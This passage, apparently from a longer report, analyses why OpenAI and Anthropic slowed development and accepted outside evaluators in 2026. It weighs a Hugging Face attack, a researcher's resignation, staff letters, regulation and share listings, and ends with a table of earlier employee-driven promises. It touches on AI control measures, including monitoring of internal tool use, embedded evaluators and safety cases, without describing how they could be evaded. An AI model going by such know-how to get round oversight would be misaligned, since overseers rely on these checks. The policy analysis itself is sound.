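Some of the restraint that staff might claim credit for began before their public protests. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its questions had held up models at other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this but noted that nobody had explained when or why the committee used its power.

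Anthropic started building its system of outside evaluators in 2025, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Coxon's resignation may have sped up the October 2026 agreement, but it did not start the relationship.

OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood began on 21 July, a week before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so neither can have caused it. Private warnings might have, because two OpenAI employees had complained to executives months earlier about poor monitoring, which was the subject of the trial. Nobody has said publicly whether the complaints and the trial were connected.

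OpenAI's August pause also came before Coxon's resignation, though after the July letter. Altman said at the time that the company had always intended to act if models became capable faster than it could make them safe. The week before, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. For a few weeks, OpenAI's public position was more cautious than Anthropic's.

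### Which cause mattered most

The attack on Hugging Face best explains why OpenAI changed how it trains and tests its models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had restructured its research systems after the attack. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of them that involves tools. It also requires a "safety case", a documented argument that a model is safe enough for the next stage.

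Two employees had warned executives about monitoring before the attack, but OpenAI acted only after it. Their warnings may still have been useful, because people inside the company already knew what needed fixing.

The attack also had a large indirect effect through staff. METR's report on it was, in Coxon's words, "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and he resigned within two weeks. Days later, Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing. Coxon might have stayed without the attack, and if he had kept quiet, the attack might have led only to better security at one company.

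Leaders' own beliefs must explain part of what companies do. Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), so the company was probably discussing it before Coxon's posts. Amodei has worried about AI risk since at least 2016.

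But those beliefs don't explain the timing very well. Amodei had known about the attack since July, and in mid-August his company still insisted it had no need to pause. He called for slower development in the same week that his colleague Coxon resigned with a warning read around the world and staff urged executives to stop. He did not mention Coxon among his reasons, but he did link his phrase "pacing the frontier" to the staff letter, which he had signed.

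Fear of regulation seems to have affected the form of OpenAI's November agreements. A company that expects compulsory audits has a reason to show that voluntary ones work. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed with the Trump administration in late September. It did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interpreted the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI did not say that. California sued the company the same week, but OpenAI had been negotiating with auditors since at least October, so the lawsuit can't have started the process.

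Of the causes, preparation for share listings is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic had already filed draft papers when Amodei wrote his essay, and some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. Outside evaluators might reassure investors who worry about an expensive accident, but if Amodei had wanted only to sell shares, he could have said something safer than that his industry should slow down. The listing also gave executives a reason to avoid losing well-known researchers while investors were watching, which would have strengthened the staff's position.

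Nobody outside the companies can measure how much each cause contributed. Based on the public evidence, the accident probably did the most to change how OpenAI works, and staff probably did the most to get both companies to make promises in September. A company's internal emails from the weeks between METR's report and Amodei's essay could show whether executives were worried about resignations.

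### How earlier promises compare

Staff and their supporters have had the most lasting success with demands that were easy to meet and check. In 2024, for example, OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements, and former employees would have known at once if the company had tried to cancel their shares.

The promise of computing power for safety is much harder to check. In August 2024, after Jan Leike and others had resigned, Altman again said that OpenAI would give safety at least 20 per cent of its computing resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The original promise was for research on aligning superintelligence. Under the new wording, OpenAI could presumably count safety work on its current products, and an outsider would need to see the company's internal accounts to tell whether it had kept even this looser promise.

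| Trigger | Reaction | Promise | What the company delivered | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Project Maven, 2018 | More than 3,000 staff signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | To let the contract end and not build AI weapons | It left Maven and published the pledge | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the press published the terms | Not to cancel vested shares, and to drop the ban on criticism | It released most former staff from the ban in writing | No reported reversal |
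| OpenAI's shortage of computing power for long-term safety, 2024 | Leike and others resigned | At least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety | Outsiders can't check | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, February 2026 | Staff signed a letter and users removed the app | Not to allow deliberate tracking of Americans | It added a clause within days | Too early to tell |
| The Hugging Face attack, July 2026 (Anthropic) | Coxon resigned and staff urged a pause | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Access for six METR staff, except to model architecture and some other data | In place in December 2026 |
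| The Hugging Face attack, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Staff at several labs urged a pause | The same access as at Anthropic | Four assessments with a narrower scope | Later stages not yet settled |

Embedded evaluators could make other promises easier to check. An evaluator with access to a lab's accounts could find out in an afternoon how much computing power its safety teams received.
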